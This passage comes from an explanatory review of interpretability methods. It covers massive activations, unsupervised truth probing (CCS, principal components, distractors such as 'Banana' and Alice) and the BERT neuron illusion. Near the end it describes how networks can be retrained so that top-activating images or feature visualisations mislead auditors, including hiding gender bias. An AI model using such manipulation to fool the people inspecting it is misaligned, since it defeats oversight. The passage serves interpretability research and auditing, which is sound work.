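All three alternatives greatly reduced the largest activation without making predictions worse, but attention sinks remained common. Letting the model scale down the output of attention depending on the current token suppressed both the large activations and the sinks, with little effect on perplexity. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier removed massive activations from a GPT-2 model, without loss of performance, by giving each attention head an extra learned key and value.

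Future models may therefore lack massive activations, but several recent ones still have them. Delisle and Tan found that the first component explained 99.7 percent of the variance in an early layer of Qwen3-8B. Training also affects how much the first component explains. In layer 3 of Pythia-160M, it explained about 93 percent of the variance in a trained model, compared with at most 5 percent in untrained copies. In the trained model, it explained only 5 percent of the variance in the initial token vectors and 6 percent after the final normalisation, so a researcher who checked only one of those points could miss the problem.

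### What happens when researchers remove them

Massive activations can be essential to a model even though they don't represent a topic. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B at the layer where they first appear, perplexity rose from 5.47 to a value too large for the computer to represent, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm, and neither did replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 texts, which left perplexity at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these activations being large, but hardly on their small differences between texts.

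Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on the first component. They replaced every token's score with the overall average and, in a separate test, with the average for tokens at the same position. The table shows the average next-token loss (lower is better).

| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
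| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

Replacing the component's value with its overall average removes the first token's large value, while replacing it with the average at the same position keeps it. In GPT-2 and Llama, the component evidently does little beyond marking the first position. In Qwen, position alone isn't enough to replace the component, probably because tokens in varying places also have large values.

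These results show that an intervention can seem to confirm a wrong name. A researcher who had named the component "people in the news" could remove it, see much worse predictions on news reports and take this as confirmation, even though predictions would get worse on recipes too. In the small network with easy and hard features, variance was a poor guide to importance. Here, a high-variance component matters a great deal but still doesn't represent a concept.

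*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied entries with unusually large means and variances in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Zeroing the most dominant entries in the final layer of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions, which seems to conflict with what Sun, Chen and colleagues found. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. Sun, Chen and colleagues intervened near the start of the network, whereas by the final layer no attention steps remain that could use a sink.

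### Position and word frequency

Timkey and van Schijndel mainly studied cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two vectors match and equals 1 when they are the same. In most layers of GPT-2, the average similarity between first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. In two late layers of XLNet, one of the 768 vector entries contributed over 99 percent of the average similarity between random tokens. The entries with the highest variance responded especially to full stops and to the first position. Someone who grouped tokens by similarity could therefore mistake shared position for shared meaning.

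Word frequency caused a similar problem before transformers. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the first two principal components of word vectors largely tracked how common a word was. The vectors came from methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single vector whatever its context. If such a component had "the", "of" and "and" at one end, someone might name it "grammatical words". Checking the scores of common nouns and rare prepositions would show whether the component tracked grammar or frequency.

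Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean vector and removed the top two components from GloVe and the top three from word2vec. They then compared the similarity of word pairs with human ratings on seven datasets. Agreement rose by an average of 1.7 points across the 14 comparisons. It fell in only one, GloVe on the small dataset RG65, from 77.0 to 74.4.

The first component in Delisle and Tan's transformers tracks frequency much less directly. Across eight models, a linear prediction from its score explained at most 1.4 percent of the variation in the logarithm of token frequency. But a few extreme tokens can hide a weaker pattern in a linear fit, and in Pythia-1.4B, ranking tokens by absolute score gave a correlation with frequency of about 0.54. With the first component removed, the remaining directions still predicted over 90 percent of the variation in log frequency and 68 to 95 percent in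 log position across the eight models. A later component could therefore reflect either property.

### Dropping the first token

The simplest remedy is to leave first tokens out of the analysis. Delisle and Tan recomputed the components without first tokens, then without both first tokens and special tokens, such as the marker that some models place at the start of every text. The table shows the percentage of variance that the first component explained.

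| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

Dropping the first token solves the problem in GPT-2 but barely helps in Pythia or Qwen. In Llama it works only when the text begins with the start marker. Without the marker, other tokens evidently take on large values too. Dropping the first token also discards any real content it carries, which matters if the texts are single words or begin with the name under study.

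Filtering by vector length is more general because it doesn't assume where the tokens with very large activations are. In the early layer of Qwen3-8B, excluding vectors more than five times the median length removed 0.8 percent of tokens and reduced the first component's share of the variance from 99.7 to 2.9 percent. Raising the cutoff to 20 times the median gave the same result, so the extreme tokens were clearly separate from the rest. But in a late layer, the higher cutoff removed no tokens.

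Leaving out the longest activation vectors causes problems when researchers apply the results to all tokens. Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 activations without these vectors, and it reconstructed ordinary tokens about as well as a standard autoencoder. But when they replaced the activations at every token with its reconstructions, GPT-2's loss was 5.3, compared with 4.1 for the standard autoencoder.

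### Centring by position and rescaling entries

Centring by position subtracts a separate average for the first tokens, the second tokens and so on. In the invented example, this would remove the large value completely. It works less well for large values at full stops, which occur at different positions in different texts. It also removes anything that varies regularly with position. If every prompt in a dataset follows the same template, for example, subtracting these averages hides how the model represents the template's words.

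Standardising, which divides each centred entry by its standard deviation, worked best of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel compared. It brought word similarities closer to human judgements in nearly all layers of the four models, but not in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it left the variances unchanged.

Equal variances don't guarantee a good list of top-activating examples, however. In the invented example, the large entry has a standard deviation of 31.6, and first tokens are still 31.6 standard deviations from its average after standardising. Suppose a component gives this entry a weight of 0.3 and the component's scores have a standard deviation of 2. The entry alone would put first tokens' scores almost five standard deviations from the average, enough to fill the top of most lists. Standardising also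 magnifies entries that are mostly noise and discards real differences in scale.

Whitening goes further by giving every direction the same variance, so after complete whitening, principal component analysis can no longer rank directions. Delisle and Tan used partial whitening to train sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoders' error outside the first component fell by 39 percent, but their total error was 2.4 times that of standard autoencoders.

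### Discarding the leading components

Mu and Viswanath suggest removing about one component for every 100 vector entries. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven from transformers with 768-entry vectors. This generally helped, but agreement with human judgements stayed poor in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one component gave better results in RoBERTa. No number helped much in the final layer of GPT-2.

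Discarding a component may remove the concept the researcher wants. Once the extreme tokens are excluded, the first component might represent something like the language or subject of the text. Removing it also removes part of every feature that isn't at right angles to it. Researchers should therefore inspect components before discarding them, and report how many they removed and why.

Delisle and Tan subtract the first component before training a sparse autoencoder and add it back to the output. The language model still receives the large values it depends on, and the autoencoder no longer has to reconstruct them. Standard autoencoders rebuilt the component from different features in each training run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run.

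These features also received poor names. One language model described each feature from examples of its activations, and another tried to predict from the description where the feature would activate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, descriptions of GPT-2's 100 most damaging features scored 0.47, compared with 0.75 for random features. When the first component was subtracted before training, the most damaging features scored 0.73. The gain was much smaller when the two language models swapped roles, and the subtraction lowered scores for Llama-3.1-8B, so it doesn't always produce better names. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) also reports that the features most closely aligned with the leading components were generally not immediately interpretable.

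Researchers can also avoid mixing first tokens with ordinary ones by analysing a single position in each text. *Fresh in memory* (2025) used only the last token to look for a signal of how recently a model had learned something in training. The first component explained less than 7 percent of the variance, and the first ten explained less than 30 percent in total. No extreme token dominated the analysis, but a plot of the first two components still didn't separate older from newer information. A linear probe found the signal along directions with little variance.

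## Looking for truth with the first principal component

A language model's activations may contain information about whether a statement is true, even when the model writes something false. For example, a model that imitates human text can repeat a common misconception even though it has learned the correct answer. Training a linear probe to detect truth requires labelled statements, which people cannot supply for questions they cannot answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) therefore presents methods for finding truth without labels, including one that uses the first principal component.

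Researchers call this goal unsupervised knowledge discovery. "Knowledge" here means only information about the world that the model's weights encode. Whether language models know or believe anything in a fuller sense is disputed.

### Contrast pairs

Burns and colleagues write every question twice, once with each answer, to form a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the answers are "positive" and "negative". The researchers record the activation vector of the last token in each text.

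The texts in a pair are almost identical, so most of what the model represents about the question is the same in both. They differ in the answer word and in whether the answer is true. To remove the effect of the answer word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average vector of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text's vector, then do the same for the "no" texts. They also rescale each group, but found this less essential.

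### Two ways to find a direction

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, trains a linear probe that converts each vector into a probability that the text is true. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, so for each question the probe has to minimise

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for every text without penalty, so the second term penalises uncertainty. The loss is 0.25 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, 0.05 when they are 0.9 and 0.2, and zero when they are 1 and 0.

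The principal-component method is simpler. It subtracts the "no" vector from the "yes" vector in each pair, finds the first principal component of these differences, and splits the questions by whether their scores on this component are above or below zero.

Neither method determines which side means "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. Random guesses scored this way would average about 52 percent on 400 test questions.

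They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The table shows average accuracy in percent. T0 has its own column because its training included nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Labels | Five other models | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, balanced between the two options | No | 67.2 | 90.5 |
| CCS | No | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| First principal component | No | 70.1 | 65.3 |
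| Linear probe | Yes | 83.7 | 90.5 |

In the five other models, the first component did almost as well as CCS and slightly better than the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often a high-variance direction in these differences. T0 is an exception. The labelled probe could easily read the right answers from its activations, but the first component often captured something else.

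CCS also worked on new tasks. After training only on Amazon product reviews, it averaged 71.8 percent accuracy across datasets, so it had learned more than which answer word was usually right in one dataset.

In another test, the researchers began each prompt with absurdly wrong answers to other questions. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 and the first component fell only from 78.8 to 76.7. Correct answers at the start had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model without leading it to imitate falsehoods. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that the model's activations still encode the truth when its output is deliberately false.

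### What the proof covers

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) argues that CCS has no special connection to knowledge. Its first theorem covers any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for the "yes" text and 0 for the "no" text when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the same as for a perfect truth detector.

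The second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair, replacing each probability *p* with 1 − *p* gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The first term of the loss stays at 0.01. The second term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, so Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, which keeps the total loss the same. Reversing the answers to selected questions can therefore make any probe track any chosen property without changing its loss.

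The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. For example, a linear probe cannot express "the answer is always yes". This rule requires a positive logit for every "yes" text and a negative one for every "no" text, but subtracting the means gives both groups the same average logit. For other properties, if the vectors have more entries than there are texts, a linear probe can usually fit almost any division of the training questions. If there are many more texts than entries, it can fit only properties that the activations reflect.

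The theorems do not apply to the principal-component method, which uses no probabilities or consistency loss. The data determine the first component, apart from its sign, unless the two largest eigenvalues are equal. The component tracks truth only if truth explains more of the variance in the differences than anything else. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies a similar assumption in CCS, that knowledge is the most salient feature left after the means are subtracted.

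### "Banana", "Shed" and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested both methods on three models: T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the larger Chinchilla-70B. In their first experiment, the models read film reviews from the IMDb dataset. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to those in the other half.

Without the inserted words "Banana" and "Shed", the unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately from Chinchilla's activations. With them, accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. The first principal component mostly separated reviews containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed". The outcome of CCS depended on the probe's random starting values, and many of the 50 probes identified the inserted word with 100 percent accuracy. A plot of the first three components still showed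 the difference between good and bad reviews, but less prominently.

A simplified example shows how the inserted word can dominate the first principal component, even though it is the same in both texts of a pair and would be expected to cancel. Let *S* be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let *W* be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". All four combinations are equally common. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* be the sizes of four parts of the activation vector that lie at right angles to each other.

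| Part of the activation vector | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | Difference after subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word | *a* | −*a* | 0 |
| Inserted word | *bW* | *bW* | 0 |
| Whether the answer fits the review | *cS* | −*cS* | 2*cS* |
| Combination of answer and inserted word | *eW* | −*eW* | 2*eW* |

The inserted word cancels, however large *b* is, but its combination with the answer word does not. If *e* is larger than *c*, the first component separates "Banana" from "Shed". Something like this combination must have been present in Chinchilla's activations, or the differences could not have revealed the word. (Farquhar and colleagues also rescaled the "positive" and "negative" texts separately, which could leave a small remnant of the word itself.)

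The results varied between models and datasets. On DBpedia, where the task was to choose the right topic for a text, Chinchilla's first component tracked the correct choice and the second tracked the inserted word, so the method still worked. T5-FLAN-XXL was generally less affected by the inserted word. For T5-11B on DBpedia, every unsupervised method was close to chance, although a probe trained on labelled data could solve the task.

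The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated whether she thought the review was positive or negative. Her view was chosen at random. In Chinchilla and T5-11B, one mention was enough for the unsupervised methods to detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In T5-FLAN-XXL, it took several repetitions.

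"Alice's opinion" may itself be the wrong name for this direction. Farquhar and colleagues note that it could just track whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matches the answer at the end of the prompt. Paraphrasing her opinion without either word would help to separate the two explanations.

In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion about the text. Earlier examples in the prompt showed that she answered topic questions correctly unless the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Half the test texts were about companies. On those texts, almost half the CCS probes for Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer, while the first component stayed accurate. But a plot of the leading components showed four clusters, which one could divide by topic or by Alice's answer.

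Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the first component agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent methods that are each 80 percent accurate would agree on 68 percent of questions. The higher agreement suggests that the consistency condition adds little, but it isn't evidence that the methods failed to find truth, because two methods that both found truth would also agree.

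### True and false statements on curated data

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They reported that in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements separated along the top two principal components, although the analysis used no labels. In the 13-billion model, the first component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including less tidy ones from earlier research.

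They had built the datasets so that little besides truth varied. The statements in each dataset shared a topic and sentence pattern. False city statements used each country about as often as true ones did, so statements ending in a name like "China" were not disproportionately true. The number comparisons used only numbers between 51 and 99, because the size of the numbers dominated the leading components when the range was wider. Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed ambiguous words from the translation dataset by hand.

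The choice of token mattered too. The researchers swapped activations between prompts and found that the vector at the final full stop strongly affected whether the model called a statement true. When they analysed the vector at the last word instead, the leading components sometimes grouped statements by that word, regardless of whether they were true.

Manual curation therefore removed whatever would have explained more variance than truth, which the unsupervised method could not do itself. This curation also required knowing which statements were true. Sharkey and colleagues make the related point that CCS still needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

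Even on the curated data, the first component could have been given names other than "truth". Among the plain city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model assigned, so "probable" would also fit, as would "the city and the country belong together". Negation distinguishes these names, since "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though the two places belong together. In a middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false plain statements was roughly at right angles to the direction for negated statements. The two directions were opposite in earlier layers and aligned in later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first represents something like close association and later a more general notion of truth.

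### Transfer and intervention

Marks and Tegmark then trained probes, most of them on labeled data, and tested them on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, half using "larger" and half using "smaller", were over 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish translations. As a control, they trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements tended to be improbable, so probability alone cannot explain the transfer.

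For the interventions, they showed a model two labelled translations and a third to judge, then shifted its activations near the end of the third statement. In the table, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model judged a false statement to be true as confidently as it would a true one, or the reverse. A "difference of averages" is the average vector of the true (or likely) texts minus that of the false (or unlikely) ones.

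| Direction and training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Difference of averages, number comparisons | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Difference of averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression, cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
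| CCS, cities and negations | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The direction found from statements about cities and their negations almost completely reversed the models' judgements of Spanish translations, which is good evidence that it matters beyond geography. But the placebo, a direction found from likely and unlikely text, also had a large effect, and in the 13-billion-parameter model its effect was larger than that of the truth direction found from number comparisons. As with the chess pins, a large effect does not by itself justify naming a direction "truth".

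The choice of test statements partly explains the strong placebo. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 among the plain translations, so a push towards "probable" was nearly a push towards "true". Negated translations would be a better test because the correlation was −0.89 among them. None of the interventions moved activations along the first component, so they did not test it. Marks and Tegmark add that their statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

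### Negation in newer models

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found the same reversal under negation. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on similar statements, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked almost every false negated statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked well on negated statements. A researcher who chose a layer only by probe accuracy on plain statements could easily pick one where the direction tracks association.

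Fine-tuning can also change what a direction tracks. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies a probe trained on plain statements about cities to negated ones in two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. It measures the gap between the average scores of true and false statements in standard deviations, which is negative when false statements score higher. The last two columns convert this gap to approximate accuracy, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

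| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −1.28 | +0.69 | 26% | 63% |
| Apertus | −1.43 | +3.05 | 24% | 94% |

Before fine-tuning, the direction evidently tracked whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". These results fit the hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that whether a probe trained on plain statements works on negated ones depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. The paper tests this with plain and negated statements about the same facts, drawn from six topics, in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

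Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that language models may learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so recognising them helps a model predict what comes next. Their one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false statements along a direction. The researchers also found supporting evidence in pretrained language models.

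If larger models learn truth for this reason, the direction might partly represent how reliable the surrounding text is. It could then respond to a speaker like Alice, whose opinions help predict the next word. The negation results don't test this, and Farquhar and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence on stated opinions.

### Whether the distractors were unfair

One defence of the unsupervised methods is that they were misled by features that Farquhar and colleagues planted, and the researchers themselves consider "Banana" and "Shed" unrealistic. The even split also helped the distractor, because a feature of a given size has the most variance when it is present in half the pairs. A feature present in 5 percent of pairs would need to be 2.3 times as large to have the same variance. The prompt about Alice also helped the distractor, since it told the model that everyone copied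 her answers. In the subtler experiment with companies, Chinchilla's first component gave the right answers.

But the first component also fails when nobody has planted a distracting feature. In Burns and colleagues' results, it was 25 points less accurate on T0 than a probe trained with labels. In the company experiment, T5-11B's unsupervised classifiers mostly separated companies from other topics even with the ordinary prompt, which contained no wrong answers from Alice, although the researchers had still chosen to make half of the texts about companies. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the first component was more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. If the component reliably tracked knowledge, its accuracy should not depend so much on the prompt's wording.

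In 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog tested methods on data that already contained distractors. Each task allowed two predictions, the one the prompt asked for and another to be avoided. Most methods found the more salient of the two, which was political leaning in the LIAR dataset and toxicity in a dataset of online comments. An ensemble based on principal component analysis avoided political leaning on LIAR but did not avoid the distractor in the comments.

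The defence therefore succeeds against the claim that these methods usually find something other than truth, because planted distractors do not show how often natural ones dominate. It does not restore the original argument for the methods, which was that truth has a structure few other features share. In an online summary, Farquhar and colleagues put the chance that CCS will not be directly helpful for alignment at over 95 percent, and the same chance for the wider class of consistency-based methods at 70 percent.

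Another suggestion, which Burns made in 2022, is that only a few features resemble truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long, because predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent what many different groups believe. A few easy questions with known answers would eliminate "Banana" from the list, but not the beliefs of an expert who is right about everything easy and wrong about some hard questions. Eliminating those beliefs would require labels for the hard questions, which people lack.

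## BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changes with the text collection

Marks and Tegmark had to choose their statements carefully before they found truth along a leading component. The choice of texts also matters for top-activating examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences from four collections by how strongly they activated the same neurons, and many neurons seemed to mean something different in each collection.

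BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018. It reads a whole sentence at once, whereas GPT-2 reads from left to right. It puts a special marker token before each sentence, and researchers often use that token's final-layer vector as a summary of the sentence. The vector has 768 entries, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons. They computed it for 624,712 sentences:

- 164,246 from questions on the website Quora
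- 58,645 from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 from a random part of English Wikipedia
- 198,085 from online novels

### Neuron 221

On the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "questions about song lyrics" would be a natural name for the neuron. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

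Each of these patterns is clear in its own collection and absent from the top sentences of the other two. A broader description might cover all three. The nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues quote all contain a proper name, and eight contain at least two, so the neuron might respond to names. But most Wikipedia sentences contain names, and nine sentences are too few to tell. A better test would compare the neuron's activation on sentences with and without names within each collection.

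### How often annotators saw a pattern

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers showed annotators lists of ten sentences. Each list contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a shared property in each list, either a subject or something formal like sentence length. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the list was random.

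| How the ten sentences were chosen | Lists | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so Sharkey and colleagues' worry about arbitrary directions was justified here. The patterns annotators found were also equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random lists. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related failure of automated scores.

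With so few lists, the study could have missed a difference of up to about 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions. Its "neurons" were also entries of a token's vector, not units in an MLP's hidden layer, so there was little reason to expect them to have clearer meanings than other directions. MLP neurons might have had clearer meanings.

The text collection affected how interpretable a direction looked. Counting neurons and random directions together, both annotators saw a pattern in 42 of 46 lists from Quora and Wikipedia but in only 5 of 12 lists from novels.

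Bolukbasi and colleagues do not report how often a neuron kept the same pattern across collections. The closest figure is an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, after they merged descriptions with the same meaning. A neuron with one stable meaning would have one pattern, so the average suggests that changes of meaning were common. It can't be converted into a rate, because some lists had no pattern and one list could have several.

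### Why the end of almost any direction looks coherent

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the activations. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, so a linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. Within each region, sentences with similar content lie close together.

An invented example with two-entry vectors illustrates this. Each collection has three tight clusters of sentences, and the last two columns give each cluster's scores along two directions.

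| Collection | Cluster | Position | Score along (0.8, 0.6) | Score along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Questions | Mathematics | (−3, 4) | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Questions | Travel | (0, −5) | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Encyclopedia | Battles | (3, 1) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Encyclopedia | Census data | (−1, 3) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Encyclopedia | Law | (1, −3) | −1.0 | −1.8 |

Someone naming the directions from their top examples would call both "songs" when using the questions and "battles" when using the encyclopedia, although neither direction was chosen to represent anything. Some cluster of sentences always lies furthest along a direction, and the sentences in it resemble each other, so the top-activating examples look coherent. If only a few clusters lie near the edge of the data, many directions will share the same top examples.

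Among the Quora questions, the 1 percent of sentences that lay furthest from the others took up 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of those lists. But these outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1 percent of sentences, and even the most distant 10 percent.

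Merging collections doesn't necessarily help. In the invented example, a merged list would contain only songs. In BERT, the activation ranges of two collections' top tens overlapped in only 38 percent of comparisons. In the rest, a merged top ten would have come entirely from one collection. *NeuronScope* (2026) pools strongly activating passages from chat logs and web pages for three recent language models. Researchers who pool texts this way should check how many examples each source contributes, or read a separate list for each source.

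To test whether local similarity explained the patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar each top sentence was to its ten nearest neighbours and how similar the top sentences were to each other. If the top sentences are all from one neighbourhood, the histograms of these two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without one (p = 0.0004). The difference is in the predicted direction, but both scores are tiny. I read this as evidence that local similarity contributes to the patterns, which is a weaker conclusion than the researchers' view that it is their main source.

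Annotators also contributed to the illusion. One recorded 1.6 patterns per list and another only 0.56, and they disagreed over 38 percent of the random lists, which suggests that some patterns depended on who was reading.

### What the highest and lowest inputs leave open

A larger text collection might contain better examples, but even the best possible examples leave most of a unit's behaviour undetermined. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Don't trust your eyes* for feature visualisation, which adjusts a noisy image until it activates a unit as strongly as possible. The proofs assume a perfect search, so a researcher knows exactly which inputs give the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are.

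Here is a small case. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be two properties of a chess position, check and a forced king move, each measured from 0 to 1. Two units compute

f = 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂

g = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂

Units f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when both properties are fully present and their minimum of 0 when both are absent. A researcher who sees only these extremes can't tell them apart. On a check that doesn't force the king to move, however, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

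A researcher who knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations can guess the midpoint for any new input and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues show that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting from these two extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another with the same extremes on which the prediction is off by at least half the range for some input. Nor can a researcher reliably tell from the extremes whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Stronger assumptions can help. For example, if a unit's activation can change only slowly as the input changes, the extremes are enough to tell which one is closer.

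The same reasoning applies to top-activating examples from a dataset, which show the activation on perhaps twenty inputs but not on any others. The theorem proves that a misleading counterpart exists for every unit, but it doesn't establish how often training produces one.

### Networks altered to change their top images

Someone who controls a network can deliberately build misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues gave an image classifier a small circuit that distinguished photographs from synthetic images. One unit then responded to feathers in photographs, while its feature visualisation showed a doughnut. With a further change, they could make visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The classifier's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

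Ordinary photographs can be misleading too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, to keep its predictions the same while pushing the activations of each channel's top ten images towards zero. (A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter across an image.) When they did this to a whole late layer, the top images shown in the paper were almost completely replaced, usually by images of other things, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

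Another version of the attack moved goldfish photographs into the top ten of many channels at once. The rest of the ranking changed much less. The rank correlation between activations before and after the attack averaged 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A researcher reading only the top images would therefore rename a channel whose responses to most photographs had changed little.

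The researchers also used the method to hide signs of gender bias. They retrained the network so that 200 neurons responded more similarly to pictures of men and women. The top images became more balanced, but the standard measures of bias in the network's predictions hardly changed. An auditor who relied on top images could wrongly conclude that the network had become fairer.

Nanfack and colleagues' attack on the top photographs left the synthetic visualisations almost unchanged. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) attacked the visualisations instead. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, they retrained a weapon detector so that the visualisation of its "assault rifle" feature showed a penguin. About 91 of the feature's top 100 photographs stayed the same, and none showed a penguin. Comparing photographs with visualisations could expose either attack, but perhaps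 not one designed to change both.

All these attacks require someone to alter the network deliberately, which is a risk when an auditor examines a model that another company trained. Ordinary training isn't optimized to rearrange the top examples, so the attacks are not evidence that it does so by accident. The BERT study is better evidence about ordinary models because the researchers used standard BERT and changed only the texts.

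Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered classifier. In roughly the first two thirds of its layers, activations from the visualisation for a class such as "cat" resembled those from cat photographs no more than activations from photographs of other classes did. This problem affects synthetic images but not real top-activating examples. That is one reason they recommend using both, and using visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them.

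### Directions that keep their meaning

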